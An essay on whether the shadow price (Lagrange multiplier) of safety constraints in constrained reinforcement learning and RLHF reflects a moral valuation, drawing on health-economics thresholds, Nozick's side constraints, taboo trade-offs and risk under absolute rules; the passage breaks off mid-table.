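Comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of a score, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged. The constant changes what a limit on the score means, though not the exchange rate between two responses. Dai and colleagues solve this with safety labels, and Huang and colleagues by measuring improvement over the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model only on comparisons, so their limit of −4 doesn't correspond to a known rate of unsafe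 responses.

Even with a meaningful zero, a limit on average cost does not limit how often the model causes harm. Suppose half of the prompts are requests for recipes, and the responses to them have a cost of −8, while the other half are requests for dangerous advice, and the responses have a cost of 2. The average is −3, which meets the later limit in Safe RLHF, but people would label 88% of the responses to the second group unsafe, or 44% of all responses. The constraint would have permitted this result, although the trained model did far better.

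The mix of prompts therefore affects λ*. Adding recipe requests lowers the average cost, which loosens the limit for the other prompts and reduces λ*. Adding attack prompts does the opposite. Engineers could stop harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones by counting only positive costs. In this example the average would then be 1, and extremely safe recipes would no longer help to meet a limit of, say, 0.1.

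### Pricing a high-confidence limit

A model's measured average cost can also meet the limit by luck. HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. One simple way to provide such a guarantee is to test the trained model on fresh prompts and require its average cost to be below the limit by a margin for sampling error. If the costs have a standard deviation of 4 and the test uses 700 responses, the margin for 95% confidence is about 0.25.

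With this margin, a limit of −4 works like a limit of −4.25. In the results for Llama, that change raises the multiplier from 0.61 to 1.66. More than half of the higher multiplier would reflect uncertainty about how harmful the model is, and engineers could lower it by collecting more data without changing the model or the limit. Testing four times as many responses would halve the margin and bring the multiplier down to about 1.

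The margin also grows with the spread of costs, so a multiplier on this stricter requirement penalises variation in harm as well as average harm. With 700 responses the effect is small, and a model could still pass while occasionally giving a catastrophic response. RAD, a 2026 method that Chittepu and colleagues also describe, addresses this by constraining the whole distribution of costs, which is equivalent to setting a separate constraint, with its own multiplier, at each level of harm.

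## Whether the price expresses a moral valuation

At a budget of 0.5, a fully trained delivery robot gives up 6 points of reward for each further violation it avoids. It is tempting to conclude that the robot, or the company that runs it, considers forcing a pedestrian aside as bad as losing 6 points. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. At the optimum, the system gives up λ* of return for each violation it avoids at the margin.
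2. What someone gives up for a thing shows how much they value it.
3. So λ* is the moral weight that the system gives to the rule.

We can grant the first step for an agent that has converged to the best policy, so the argument depends on the second. Economists take a similar step when they infer people's tastes from their purchases. A shopper who buys three loaves at £2 each and declines a fourth presumably values the third loaf at £2 or more and the fourth at less. The inference works because the shopper knows the price and chooses the quantity. If the law obliged every household to buy three loaves, the shopper would buy three whether they cost £2 or £20 each, and the price would reflect the cost of baking rather than the shopper's taste for bread.

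A constrained agent is like the shopper under that law. The designers set a limit on violations, and λ* is then the rate at which reward would rise if they loosened that limit slightly.

### One wrong, several prices

The company might also operate in a second town, where the pavements are wide and forcing people aside saves little time.

| Route | Violations per trip | Reward, first town | Reward, second town |
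|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 19 | 13 |

With the same rule and budget of 0.5, the multiplier λ* is 6 in the first town and 2 in the second. If λ* were a moral weight, the company would care three times as much about pedestrians in the first town, and would care less about them once the council widened the pavements there.

A rule has a price of zero if breaking it would bring no extra reward. No route rewards the robot for pushing people into traffic, so a rule against doing so never binds, just as the rule on proportional force hardly constrained the agents in Craftax. Yet most people would consider pushing someone into traffic far worse than forcing them to step aside. A defender of the argument can reply that an agent that gives up nothing to follow a rule doesn't reveal how much it values the rule, so a price of zero is missing evidence rather than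 a low valuation. That is fair, but a defender who says this concedes that the price and the moral weight are different quantities. The reply also doesn't account well for a company that redesigns its routes until no violation increases reward, because that company has done more for pedestrians than most and still has a multiplier of zero.

Conversely, if the designers told the robot not to step on cracks in the pavement, obeying might reduce its reward by far more than 6 points per crack avoided, although stepping on a crack harms nobody.

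Tightening the budget also raises the price, although being forced aside remains as unpleasant as before. In the first town, cutting the budget from 1.5 to 0.5 raises λ* from 3 to 6. The price rises because the frontier is concave, and it would do so for the rule about cracks as well. A defender might reply that ordinary valuations also change with quantity, since a fourth loaf is worth less than the first. For the robot, this would mean that each violation is worse when there are fewer of them. The moral harm of each violation seems more likely to stay constant or to increase as violations become more common. The tenth pedestrian of the day has as much to complain about as the first, and a street where robots routinely push people around may be worse than the sum of the individual incidents.

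### A designer who knows the price

In all these cases, someone fixed the budget without considering the price. A designer could instead study the whole frontier V(d) before choosing a budget. If she thinks forcing a pedestrian aside is as bad as losing 4 points, she should loosen the budget as long as the next violation adds more than 4 points. In the first town, the first violation per trip adds 6 and the second adds 3, so she sets the budget at 1. Any λ from 3 to 6 is optimal there, which includes her valuation of 4. On a smooth frontier, the price at her chosen budget would be exactly 4.

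The argument is strongest when the designer knows the price and chooses the quantity, as a shopper does when deciding how many loaves to buy. The price then does express her valuation. But she needed that valuation to choose the budget, so the multiplier gives her no new information about what she values. It can give an outsider that information if the outsider knows she chose the budget this way.

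The budget can help show whether the price expresses a moral valuation. If every violation is equally bad, a designer of this kind would choose 0.5 in the first town only if her valuation were exactly 6. A valuation between 3 and 6 would lead her to choose 1, and one above 6 would lead her to choose zero. A round number such as 0.5 is more likely to come from a regulation, an insurer or a guess. In the second town, where the first violation brings only 2, a designer with a valuation of 4 would set the budget at zero. A company with budgets of 0.5 and prices of 6 and 2 in the two towns can't have set both budgets from a single constant valuation.

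A designer might also learn the price later and leave the budget alone. If she is free to change the budget, she has turned down about 6 points of reward per extra violation, which suggests that she values avoiding one at 6 points or more. This is only a lower bound, because someone who thinks the rule should never be traded for reward would also turn down 6 points, or any larger number.

### Resilient constrained learning

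Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, automate the informed designer's choice. Their method starts from a nominal limit and lets training exceed it by an amount u, at a cost h(u) that the user defines. The cost is zero at u = 0 and rises at a constant or increasing rate. Translated to a CMDP, the problem is:

maximise J_R − h(u) subject to J_C ≤ d + u, with u ≥ 0

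Increasing u slightly raises the return by λ* per unit and raises the cost by the slope h′(u). If the best u is above zero, the two must be equal:

h′(u*) = λ*

Hounie and colleagues call this balance a resilient equilibrium, after ecosystems that adapt to disruption. They prove that it exists when the frontier has the usual shape, and that it is unique if h is strictly convex. Their algorithm adds one update to dual ascent:

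u ← max(0, u + η_u(λ − h′(u)))

Here η_u is a step size. The limit loosens while the price of complying exceeds the marginal cost of relaxing, and it tightens again when the price is lower. With a nominal budget of zero, the two towns would end up as follows:

| Relaxation cost h(u) | Budget, first town | λ*, first town | Budget, second town | λ*, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
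| 2u² | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4u² | 0.75 | 6 | 0.25 | 2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the designers come to regard the same violations as four times as harmful, but this changes only the budget, and the price in the second town stays at 2. Within each row, the designers hold one view of harm, but the two towns have different prices because the marginal harm depends on how many violations the robot commits. The valuation is therefore the whole function h, and λ* is its slope at a single point.

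The slope is constant only if h is linear. Hounie and colleagues show that a linear cost γu amounts to training with a fixed penalty of γ, as long as the agent does not fall below the nominal limit. In that case the price matches the valuation because the designers set γ themselves.

The method also handles budgets that cannot be met. When roadworks closed route A, λ rose without limit under a budget of 0.5. With a relaxation cost of 2u², the budget in the first town would instead loosen to 1.25 and λ would settle at 3.

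*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extended the method to agents that act step by step. One experiment used a larger version of the task with two posts and a base, and set minimum times at the posts that the robot could not both meet. A conventional method produced a policy that never monitored the base, while the resilient method divided the robot's time among all three places. In the smaller version of the task, the algorithms relaxed one minimum more than the other, depending on how hard each was to meet.

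#### Who supplies the harm function

Both papers let the user choose h. In their main experiments it is a multiple of u², and the researchers vary the multiple to see its effect. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which relaxes constraints in the fine-tuning of language models, treats the multiple as a tunable parameter because the right amount of relaxation is generally unknown in advance. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives that the relaxation is λ/β when h(u) = (β/2)u². An engineer can choose β by looking at accuracy, without judging how bad a violation is.

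Squaring also has a moral consequence, which is that the method loosens every binding limit at least slightly, however large β is. The slope of u² at zero is zero, so the first small excess adds almost no penalty. Designers who want to keep a limit in place unless its multiplier is large can add a linear term. With h(u) = 7u + u², the robot in the first town would stay at its nominal budget of zero, because even the smallest excess would add a penalty of at least 7 points per unit and bring only 6 points of reward per unit.

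The engineering problems also differ from moral rules in a deeper way. Hounie and colleagues trained image classifiers to cope with rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures. Their method relaxed these requirements most when they did not match how the pictures in the dataset varied. On handwritten digits shifted at random, accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.7% under the strict requirements and 94.6% with none. Relaxing a requirement that was hard to meet made sense because it was often a poor guess about the task. But the loss from following a moral rule is no evidence that the rule is mistaken, even when the loss is large, as it is for a ban on child labour where child labour is most profitable.

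### The price of a healthy year

Health economists distinguish the price of a constraint from the value of what it protects. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health counts for less. Because the NHS has a limited budget, paying for a new treatment displaces other care.

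Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, estimated that each additional £12,936 of cost displaces one QALY. They compared spending and mortality across 152 local health bodies, then extended the results to quality of life. Health is the goal and money is the limited resource, so the shadow price is the health gained per extra pound, about 773 QALYs per £10 million. The £12,936 figure is the inverse of that price.

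The estimate varies as a shadow price should. Changes in spending had larger effects on health where local budgets were under more pressure, so a QALY cost less at the margin there. Between 2007 and 2008 the estimate fell by 8% in real terms, which Claxton and colleagues attribute to productivity and to a shift of money towards more valuable programmes. They warn against reading too much into small changes, but even a reliable fall of 8% would not mean that a year of life had become less valuable.

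Society's willingness to pay for a QALY is a separate quantity, which researchers usually estimate with questionnaires. *A cost-effectiveness threshold based on the marginal returns of cardiovascular hospital spending* calls it a demand-side threshold and describes it as the consumption value of health. If people would pay £30,000 for a healthy year that the NHS can produce for £13,000, this suggests the NHS budget is too small. A government that kept raising the budget until another QALY cost £30,000 would act like the designer who knows the price, and £30,000 would then be both society's willingness to pay for a QALY and the NHS's cost of producing one more.

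Confusing the price with a moral valuation can cause deaths. A treatment that costs £30 million and gains 1,000 QALYs looks acceptable to someone willing to pay £30,000 per QALY. But if the NHS gains one QALY for every £12,936 it spends on other care, funding the treatment displaces about 2,300 QALYs. Claxton and colleagues calculate that approving one drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes, before its maker agreed a discount scheme, could have cost the NHS £80 million a year and led to 411 additional deaths among other patients.

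For two decades, NICE used a threshold range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) traces that range to judgements made in the institute's early years rather than to evidence on displaced care. The government has since raised it to £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE now applies the new range to medicines. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues attribute the rise to pressure from drug companies and from the US government in trade negotiations. They argue that a threshold based on displaced care measures how productive the health service is at the margin, not willingness to pay. NICE says its committees will still consider the care that a new treatment displaces, "albeit at a higher value". However, a government's decision to pay more for a QALY does not by itself make the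 displaced care less productive.

The drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, takes the opposite view. Its *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* argues that the threshold can reflect both efficient spending and the government's willingness to pay. It could reflect both if the government also adjusted the NHS budget until the two were equal. The disagreement goes beyond the exact estimate. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists successive estimates of displaced care between £5,000 and £18,317 per QALY, all below NICE's range. A critique of the £12,936 figure by OHE, a research organisation that receives industry funding, still accepts the principle that the threshold should equal the budget cut that loses one QALY.

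Even the right kind of estimate may differ from a true shadow price, because it reflects how the NHS actually spends money, not how it could best spend it. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* gives an example in which $1 million for a new treatment displaces care worth 50 QALYs. Moving the same sum from a programme that needs $1 million per QALY to one that needs $5,000 would instead gain 200 QALYs and lose 1. To match that net gain of 199 after displacing 50, the new treatment would have to produce 249 QALYs, at about $4,000 each, although actual displacement suggests a threshold of $20,000. An inefficient health service is like an agent that has not finished training, so the first step of the argument no longer holds.

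GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, separates prices from moral valuations in its calculations. It estimates that distributing malaria nets through one charity costs about $7,000 per young child's death averted. It then compares different kinds of benefit using moral weights it chooses explicitly. The $7,000 reflects the cost and effectiveness of nets, not the value of a child's life.

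### Comparing prices across deployments

Even if prices are not valuations, they may reveal inconsistent decisions. The best-known evidence is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median medical intervention cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the median injury-prevention measure $48,000 and the median control on toxins $2.8 million. In an example that NCPA, a think tank, takes from follow-up research, radiation controls at phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved.

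The revealed-valuation argument implies that Americans value a year of life about 147 times as much when the threat is a toxin as when it is a treatable illness. Some of the gap may express a moral view, such as that companies should not impose risks on people without their consent. But many different bodies made the decisions, and it is more plausible that nobody compared them. The figures are also average costs of whole interventions rather than marginal prices, and they leave out benefits other than longer lives. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling objects that the research rests on contested moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. She also rejects the way John Graham, one of the researchers, used it to blame federal regulation for 60,000 deaths a year.

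Engineers could compare prices in the same way. In the delivery company's two towns, loosening the budget brings 6 points per extra violation allowed in one and 2 in the other. Ding and colleagues mention the general problem of how to divide a total budget among many users. The total return is highest when moving a little budget between users no longer helps, so a single price is optimal for all of them. The table counts one trip in each town.

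| Arrangement | Violations, first town | Violations, second town | Total violations | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 24 |
| One price, same total violations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| One price, same total return | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 24 |

Pedestrians in the first town can object to the single price. Although total violations stay the same, the robot now forces someone aside in their town on every trip instead of every second trip, because doing so earns more reward there than elsewhere. People in the second town are safer as a result, but those in the first town get nothing in return. The arrangement looks worse if the first town's pavements are narrow because it is poor, since its residents then bear the harm because of that poverty.

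Hounie and colleagues measured a similar effect when several clients, each with its own data, trained a shared image classifier. The strict rule limited how far the classifier's error for any client could exceed the average. Their method relaxed this rule most for clients with many examples of rare categories, for whom it was hardest to satisfy. They ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those of equal rank. Accuracy was higher under the relaxed rule in 77% to 94% of these comparisons, by at most 4.8 percentage points, while the largest losses ranged from 9.1 to 23.3 points. Hounie and colleagues state that the method should sacrifice outliers to benefit the majority.

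Those who want to minimise total harm can reply that equal budgets also have victims. In the second town, the robot forces someone aside on every second trip for a gain of only 2 points. The last arrangement in the table prevents a third of all violations at no loss to the company. People who did not know which town they would live in would have good reason to choose it, because their average risk per trip would fall from 50% to 33%. Claxton and colleagues argue similarly that whether we know which patients lose out from a decision depends on perspective, time and ignorance, so an ethical decision should treat known and unknown patients alike.

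This is a good defense of the last arrangement but not of the middle one. In the middle arrangement, the number of violations stays the same and the company keeps the 2 extra points, so someone who cares only about total harm has no reason to prefer it to equal budgets. The middle and last arrangements both have a single price, so efficiency alone doesn't determine whether the company or the pedestrians should benefit.

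The reply also assumes that every violation is equally bad. If violations become worse as they accumulate in one place, as with the relaxation cost of 2u², the best prices for the two towns are 4 and 2, and equalising them would do more harm than good. Unequal prices can also result from a deliberate guarantee. If the designers allow one violation in total but no more than 0.5 in either town, the prices remain 6 and 2. The difference of 4 is the return the company loses for each violation that the guarantee prevents it from moving from the second town to the first.

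NICE makes such an exception openly. For ultra-rare diseases it accepts between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and test. If the estimate of £12,936 per QALY is right, each QALY gained at those prices displaces about 8 to 23 QALYs for other patients.

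## Whether a moral constraint can have a price at all

Some philosophers object to putting any price on a violation. Some hold that people must not do certain things to one another, whatever they would gain. Others hold that anyone who puts a price on certain goods has misunderstood them. Both groups can accept that λ exists, because following a rule can reduce reward even if no amount of reward would justify breaking it.

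### Rights as side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints on action in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) introduces the idea by imagining a person alone in the world, constrained only by the laws of physics. Other people's rights remove further options, and the person may pursue any goal with those that remain. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) expresses this as a formula that ranks permitted courses of action by their consequences and gives every forbidden one a value of minus infinity.

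Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize total rights violations, whoever commits them. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* illustrates the difference with a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone knowingly punishes an innocent person. A utilitarian of rights would punish the innocent person, but a side constraint forbids this even though more violations will follow.

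Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. Someone who puts up with a painful operation gets the benefit later, but a person sacrificed for others gets nothing back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds this suggestive but incomplete. A utilitarian can agree that people are separate and still think it rational to minimise losses across all of them. Nozick needs a further argument that each person's separate life gives everyone else a reason not to interfere with it.

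A constrained Markov decision process resembles the utilitarianism of rights, because J_C is a total. In the *MoralityGym* dilemma described earlier, an agent that minimises deaths would push a bystander to save five others. Designers could count only the deaths that the agent causes by acting, but the agent might then harm one person today to avoid harming two tomorrow. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney says that a theory contains a constraint against an act if it forbids the act even when doing it once would prevent several later acts of the same kind. A budget of zero passes this test as long as full compliance is possible, because it leaves no violations to trade.

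Nozick did allow one kind of price, since he argues in a later chapter that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if they fully compensate that person. The compensation depends on the victim's loss, so if being forced aside is as bad for a pedestrian as losing 4 points, the company owes 4 points whether it gained 6 or 20. The multiplier depends on the company's gain instead, and the pedestrian receives nothing, because the penalty only lowers a score in the training code.

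Nozick had doubts even about full compensation. LibreTexts explains that the person who crosses the boundary would keep all the gain left after compensating the victim, and that everyone would live in fear that someone might break their arm and pay for it.

### A fixed price and a fixed limit

People who believe in side constraints can accept that the delivery robot loses 9 points per trip by never forcing anyone aside, and that the first violation would gain it 6. To them, these figures describe the options the robot has given up. Such a figure is an observer's price, and it is the agent's own rate of exchange only if the agent would break the rule for more than that amount and refuse to break it for less.

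An observer can calculate a price for a moral constraint even if the agent was trained without a multiplier. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write norms as logical formulas and search for the highest-reward policy that satisfies them. One of their examples is a home-care robot that should finish its tasks quickly but serve breakfast after the shower on most days. An observer could find the norm's price by comparing the best reward with and without it, although the robot has no rate at which it would trade the norm for reward.

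Two delivery robots can both split their trips equally between routes A and B and still differ in this respect. Suppose one uses a fixed price of λ = 6, at which the two routes tie, and happens to break ties evenly. The other has a budget of 0.5. Then a new street opens up route D, which earns 30 with one violation.

At a price of 6, route D is worth 24 and route A only 10, so the first robot takes D on every trip. The robot with the budget takes D on half its trips and A on the rest, and earns 20. Loosening its budget by 0.1 would let it move one more trip in ten from A to D and gain 2 points, so its shadow price has risen from 6 to 20.

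The table shows violations per trip for these robots and two others. The last column uses the second town from the previous section, where robots gain little from a violation because the pavements are wide.

| What the robot keeps fixed | Original routes | With route D | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price of 6 | 0 to 1 (tied) | 1 | 0 |
| A limit of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A price of 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
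| A side constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither a price nor a limit is always better for pedestrians. The robot with a fixed price forces people aside when the reward is large enough, but stops when it would gain little. The robot with a fixed limit stays within that limit even when the reward is large, but it violates the rule just as often in the second town, where it gains much less by doing so.

Neither robot treats the rule as a side constraint. The robot with a budget of 0.5 is allowed some violations even on the original routes. The robot with a price of 7 is easier to mistake for one that does treat the rule that way, because it complied fully on those routes, as it would under a budget of zero. Only route D showed that it would break the rule for enough reward.

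### Goods that people refuse to compare

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave another reason for refusing some exchanges. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains his idea that people who are committed to someone must not treat that person as comparable with things of limited value, such as money. Someone who works out how much money would make up for betraying a friend is no longer acting as a friend. This is called constitutive incommensurability because refusing to compare is part of what constitutes the relationship.

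On this view, calculating a price can itself be wrong, but only for someone who has the commitment. A parent who calculates what would make it worthwhile to abandon a child has already failed as a parent, whereas an accountant who estimates what raising the child has cost has done nothing wrong. An engineer who reads λ from a training log is like the accountant. One who uses it to decide whether to keep protecting pedestrians is more like the parent, although it is doubtful that a company's duties to strangers are like those of friends or parents.

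*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) quotes a related complaint by Elizabeth Anderson about cost-benefit analysis. She argues that people may value an endangered species as a higher good, that norms prohibit trading such goods for lower ones, and that cost-benefit analysis cannot account for this distinction. A budget fits the distinction better than a fixed penalty does, because designers can limit violations without setting an exchange rate between violations and reward. Training still produces a rate, but nobody has to treat it as a reason for any decision.

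An agent may be able to choose rationally between reward and violations even if they have no common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability, where two things cannot be compared at all. In her view only incomparability threatens rational choice, since we often rank things without measuring them.

The delivery robot can avoid even the ranking. It can discard every policy that exceeds the budget and choose the highest-reward policy from the rest, without comparing a violation with a point of reward. This stops working when limits conflict. If every open route either forces a pedestrian aside or blocks a wheelchair ramp, the designers must decide which violation is worse.

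### Outrage at taboo trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues tested how people react when someone puts a price on a value they consider sacred. In the first experiment, they recruited 127 students from US political groups and analysed the 90 who fitted one of four ideologies. The students judged five routine transactions, such as paying a house cleaner, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes or adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones, although the twelve libertarians were hardly outraged.

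In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or another boy. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought for a long time. The table gives the average outrage at his decision.

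| Decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spent the money on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People judged Robert more favorably for thinking at length when he chose between two lives, but less favorably when he weighed a life against money. Even when he saved Johnny, outrage was more than twice as high if he had hesitated. By analogy, people might condemn a company for working out the price of a violation even if it then kept its violation budget at zero.

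The experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, because the two always changed together. It also measures only whether people condemn a choice, which doesn't settle whether the choice is wrong. The taboo version describes the alternative as equipment and salaries, but these can save lives too. Claxton and colleagues' estimate implies that £1 million of other NHS care provides about 77 years of healthy life. A manager who refuses to think about the money may therefore be making a tragic choice without noticing the other patients it could help.

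Fiske and Tetlock note in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive even to be asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. But Tetlock and colleagues caution that such refusals are expressed preferences. People who actually have to choose may behave as if the sacred value had a limit.

### Lexical priority and finite thresholds

A rule has lexical priority when no amount of any other good can outweigh it. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A robot that gives lexical priority to avoiding violations first minimizes violations, then uses reward to choose among the policies that tie. No finite λ reproduces this for every possible set of routes. Any λ above 6 is enough for the original three routes, but adding route D raises the threshold to 20, and a version of D with more reward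 would raise it further.

Lexical priority also differs from a side constraint. If roadworks make some violations unavoidable, a robot that puts minimizing total violations first may deliberately harm one person to spare two. Nozick's side constraint would still forbid that harm.

Few people would keep a rule whatever happened. Nozick left open whether rights must yield to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises him for moving from the claim that something holds "to some extent" to the claim that it holds "entirely". Threshold deontologists accept the weaker claim. Like other deontologists, they think an act can be wrong even if it has the best results, but they think it becomes permissible once enough is at stake.

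Designers choose a threshold before they know the routes, although in a single choice it looks like a price. With a threshold of 15 points per violation, the robot refuses route B, which earns 6 points more than A, and accepts D, which earns 20 more. With the original three routes, this robot never violates the rule, and nobody could infer its threshold of 15 from the shadow price at zero violations, which is 6.

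The difference also appears when many small gains add up. Suppose one violation would save 0.02 points on each of 1,000 trips. If the multiplier is 15 points per violation, the total gain of 20 points justifies the violation. A threshold deontologist can reply that only preventing a disaster would justify it, and that no number of slightly faster deliveries is equivalent to that.

Even when the stakes pass the threshold that justifies breaking a constraint, the person harmed may still be owed something. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, which means infringing it without a conclusive justification. Lightly hitting someone may be justified if it saves millions of lives, but the person may still be owed an apology or compensation. An agent trained with a penalty has no incentive to make amends once the reward is large enough, unless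 the designers make that part of its task.

### Whether risk forces a finite rate

Every delivery carries some risk. Suppose even route A forces someone aside once in a million trips, so a robot can be sure of complying only if it stays in the depot and earns nothing. A robot that gives the rule lexical priority would never leave. Kanwal and colleagues argue more generally that fewer actions satisfy every rule as an agent considers more people and looks further ahead, and that eventually there may be none.

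If the robot leaves the depot, it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a violation for 10 points. Judged by expected value, it treats a violation as no worse than losing 10 million points. If it also refuses route D, it treats a violation as at least as bad as losing about 20 points. Critics conclude that any consistent agent that takes risks behaves as if it had a finite rate, which in this case lies between those two values. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem of risk with a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we do not know whether he is doing it on purpose. Michael Huemer also uses risk to argue against lexical priority in *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, published on Fake Nous.

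The conclusion requires more than consistent preferences. The standard theorem that gives every agent finite utilities also assumes continuity, which means that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is as good as Y. This assumption fails for a robot with lexical priorities, which prefers staying in the depot to any gamble with a chance of a violation. Its preferences are consistent, but it never delivers a parcel because every trip carries some chance of a violation.

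#### Ignoring small risks

A less drastic answer is to ignore risks below some probability, such as one in 10,000. The robot then accepts a one in 100,000 risk of a violation for one point but refuses a one in 1,000 risk for 1,000 points. The first choice would imply a price of at most 100,000 points per violation, and the second a price of at least a million. No single price fits both choices, so the robot takes some risks without behaving as if a violation had a finite price.

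Tarsney notes that such a threshold seems arbitrary, since it is odd for a 27% chance of breaking a promise to be fine and a 28% chance to be strictly forbidden. Makarova and Abbas, who also use probability thresholds, reply that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. Even then, someone has to judge which failure rate is acceptable.

Small risks also add up. Over 1,000 trips, a risk of one in 100,000 per trip gives about a 1% chance of a violation, a hundred times the robot's threshold. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this problem by limiting the expected total over all trips. A believer in side constraints could accept a small budget of this kind for accidents, and λ* would then measure how much reward the robot could gain by running more risk. But J_C counts both accidents and deliberate violations, so the designers would have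 to forbid the deliberate ones separately.

Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In his example, someone has a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a binding promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. Painting is worth at least 20 only if there was a promise, and the game only if there was not. Painting therefore dominates if the probability of a promise is at least a half.

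This result is less helpful for grave harms. If the probability is 40%, dominance does not forbid going to the game, and the same reasoning would not forbid a 40% chance of pushing someone into dangerous water. The threshold also depends on counting a kept promise as infinitely good. If keeping it were worth 5, painting would dominate only if the promise were certain, because only the game could reach 20.

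#### Risks that people accept

Baron and Leshner tested whether people who call a value absolute also refuse to risk it. In one experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as making a wild plant extinct. In some cases, participants said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. They still approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, approval fell to 7.5%.

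These people did not treat the value as infinite, although they withheld approval in most cases even at the lowest risk. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that some of them may have treated tiny probabilities as zero. But in a second experiment, acceptance also fell as the number of possible harms grew, and that number should make no difference if a single harm is already infinitely bad.

An agent can accept small risks of breaking a rule and still refuse to break it for certain, whatever the reward. Baron and Leshner mention the necessary condition, which is that the value of the other good has a maximum. Suppose extra reward can never be worth more than 100 to the robot, however many points it earns, and a violation is as bad as losing 1,000. The robot would then never accept a certain violation, but it would accept a risk of up to 1% for a gain worth 10. It satisfies ordinary expected utility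 theory and has finite exchange rates under risk. A fixed λ cannot represent its values, because using one means valuing every further point as much as the last.

Other philosophers defend absolute rules under risk. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that absolutists can answer their critics using orthodox expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, separates types of theory that philosophers in the debate had conflated and proves possibility and impossibility results about them. Non-absolutist deontologists can give violations a finite value. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what makes deontology distinctive, but it is the only one of these positions that a fixed λ could express directly.

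### How a trained network meets a new temptation

When an ordinary trained network acts, it turns its observations into action probabilities without computing the multiplier λ or the budget d, which remain in the training code. The agents of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues are an exception because they keep updating λ after deployment. Whether other agents keep a price, a limit or something else is an empirical question.

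There is a theoretical reason to expect a moral constraint to have a price. Suppose a robot is trained in many towns, where it always chooses between a clean route and a faster one that forces one person aside. The robot can see how much extra reward the faster route brings, which varies evenly across towns from 2 to 10 points. If the budget allows an average of 0.5 people forced aside per trip across all towns, the optimal multiplier λ* is 6, and the best policy takes the faster route wherever it brings more than 6 extra points. A fixed penalty of 6 leads to the same policy. If the network extends this pattern to a new town where the gain is 20, it will force someone aside on every trip, even though its designers set a limit. Only further training, with λ free to rise, would restore that limit.

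An experiment could test this by training four groups of networks, freezing them and offering them gains outside the training range. The table shows the share of trips on which we would expect a violation if each network extended what it had learned.

| Training | Gain of 1 (new) | Gain of 8 (familiar) | Gain of 20 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One budget of 0.5 across all towns | 0% | 100% | 100% |
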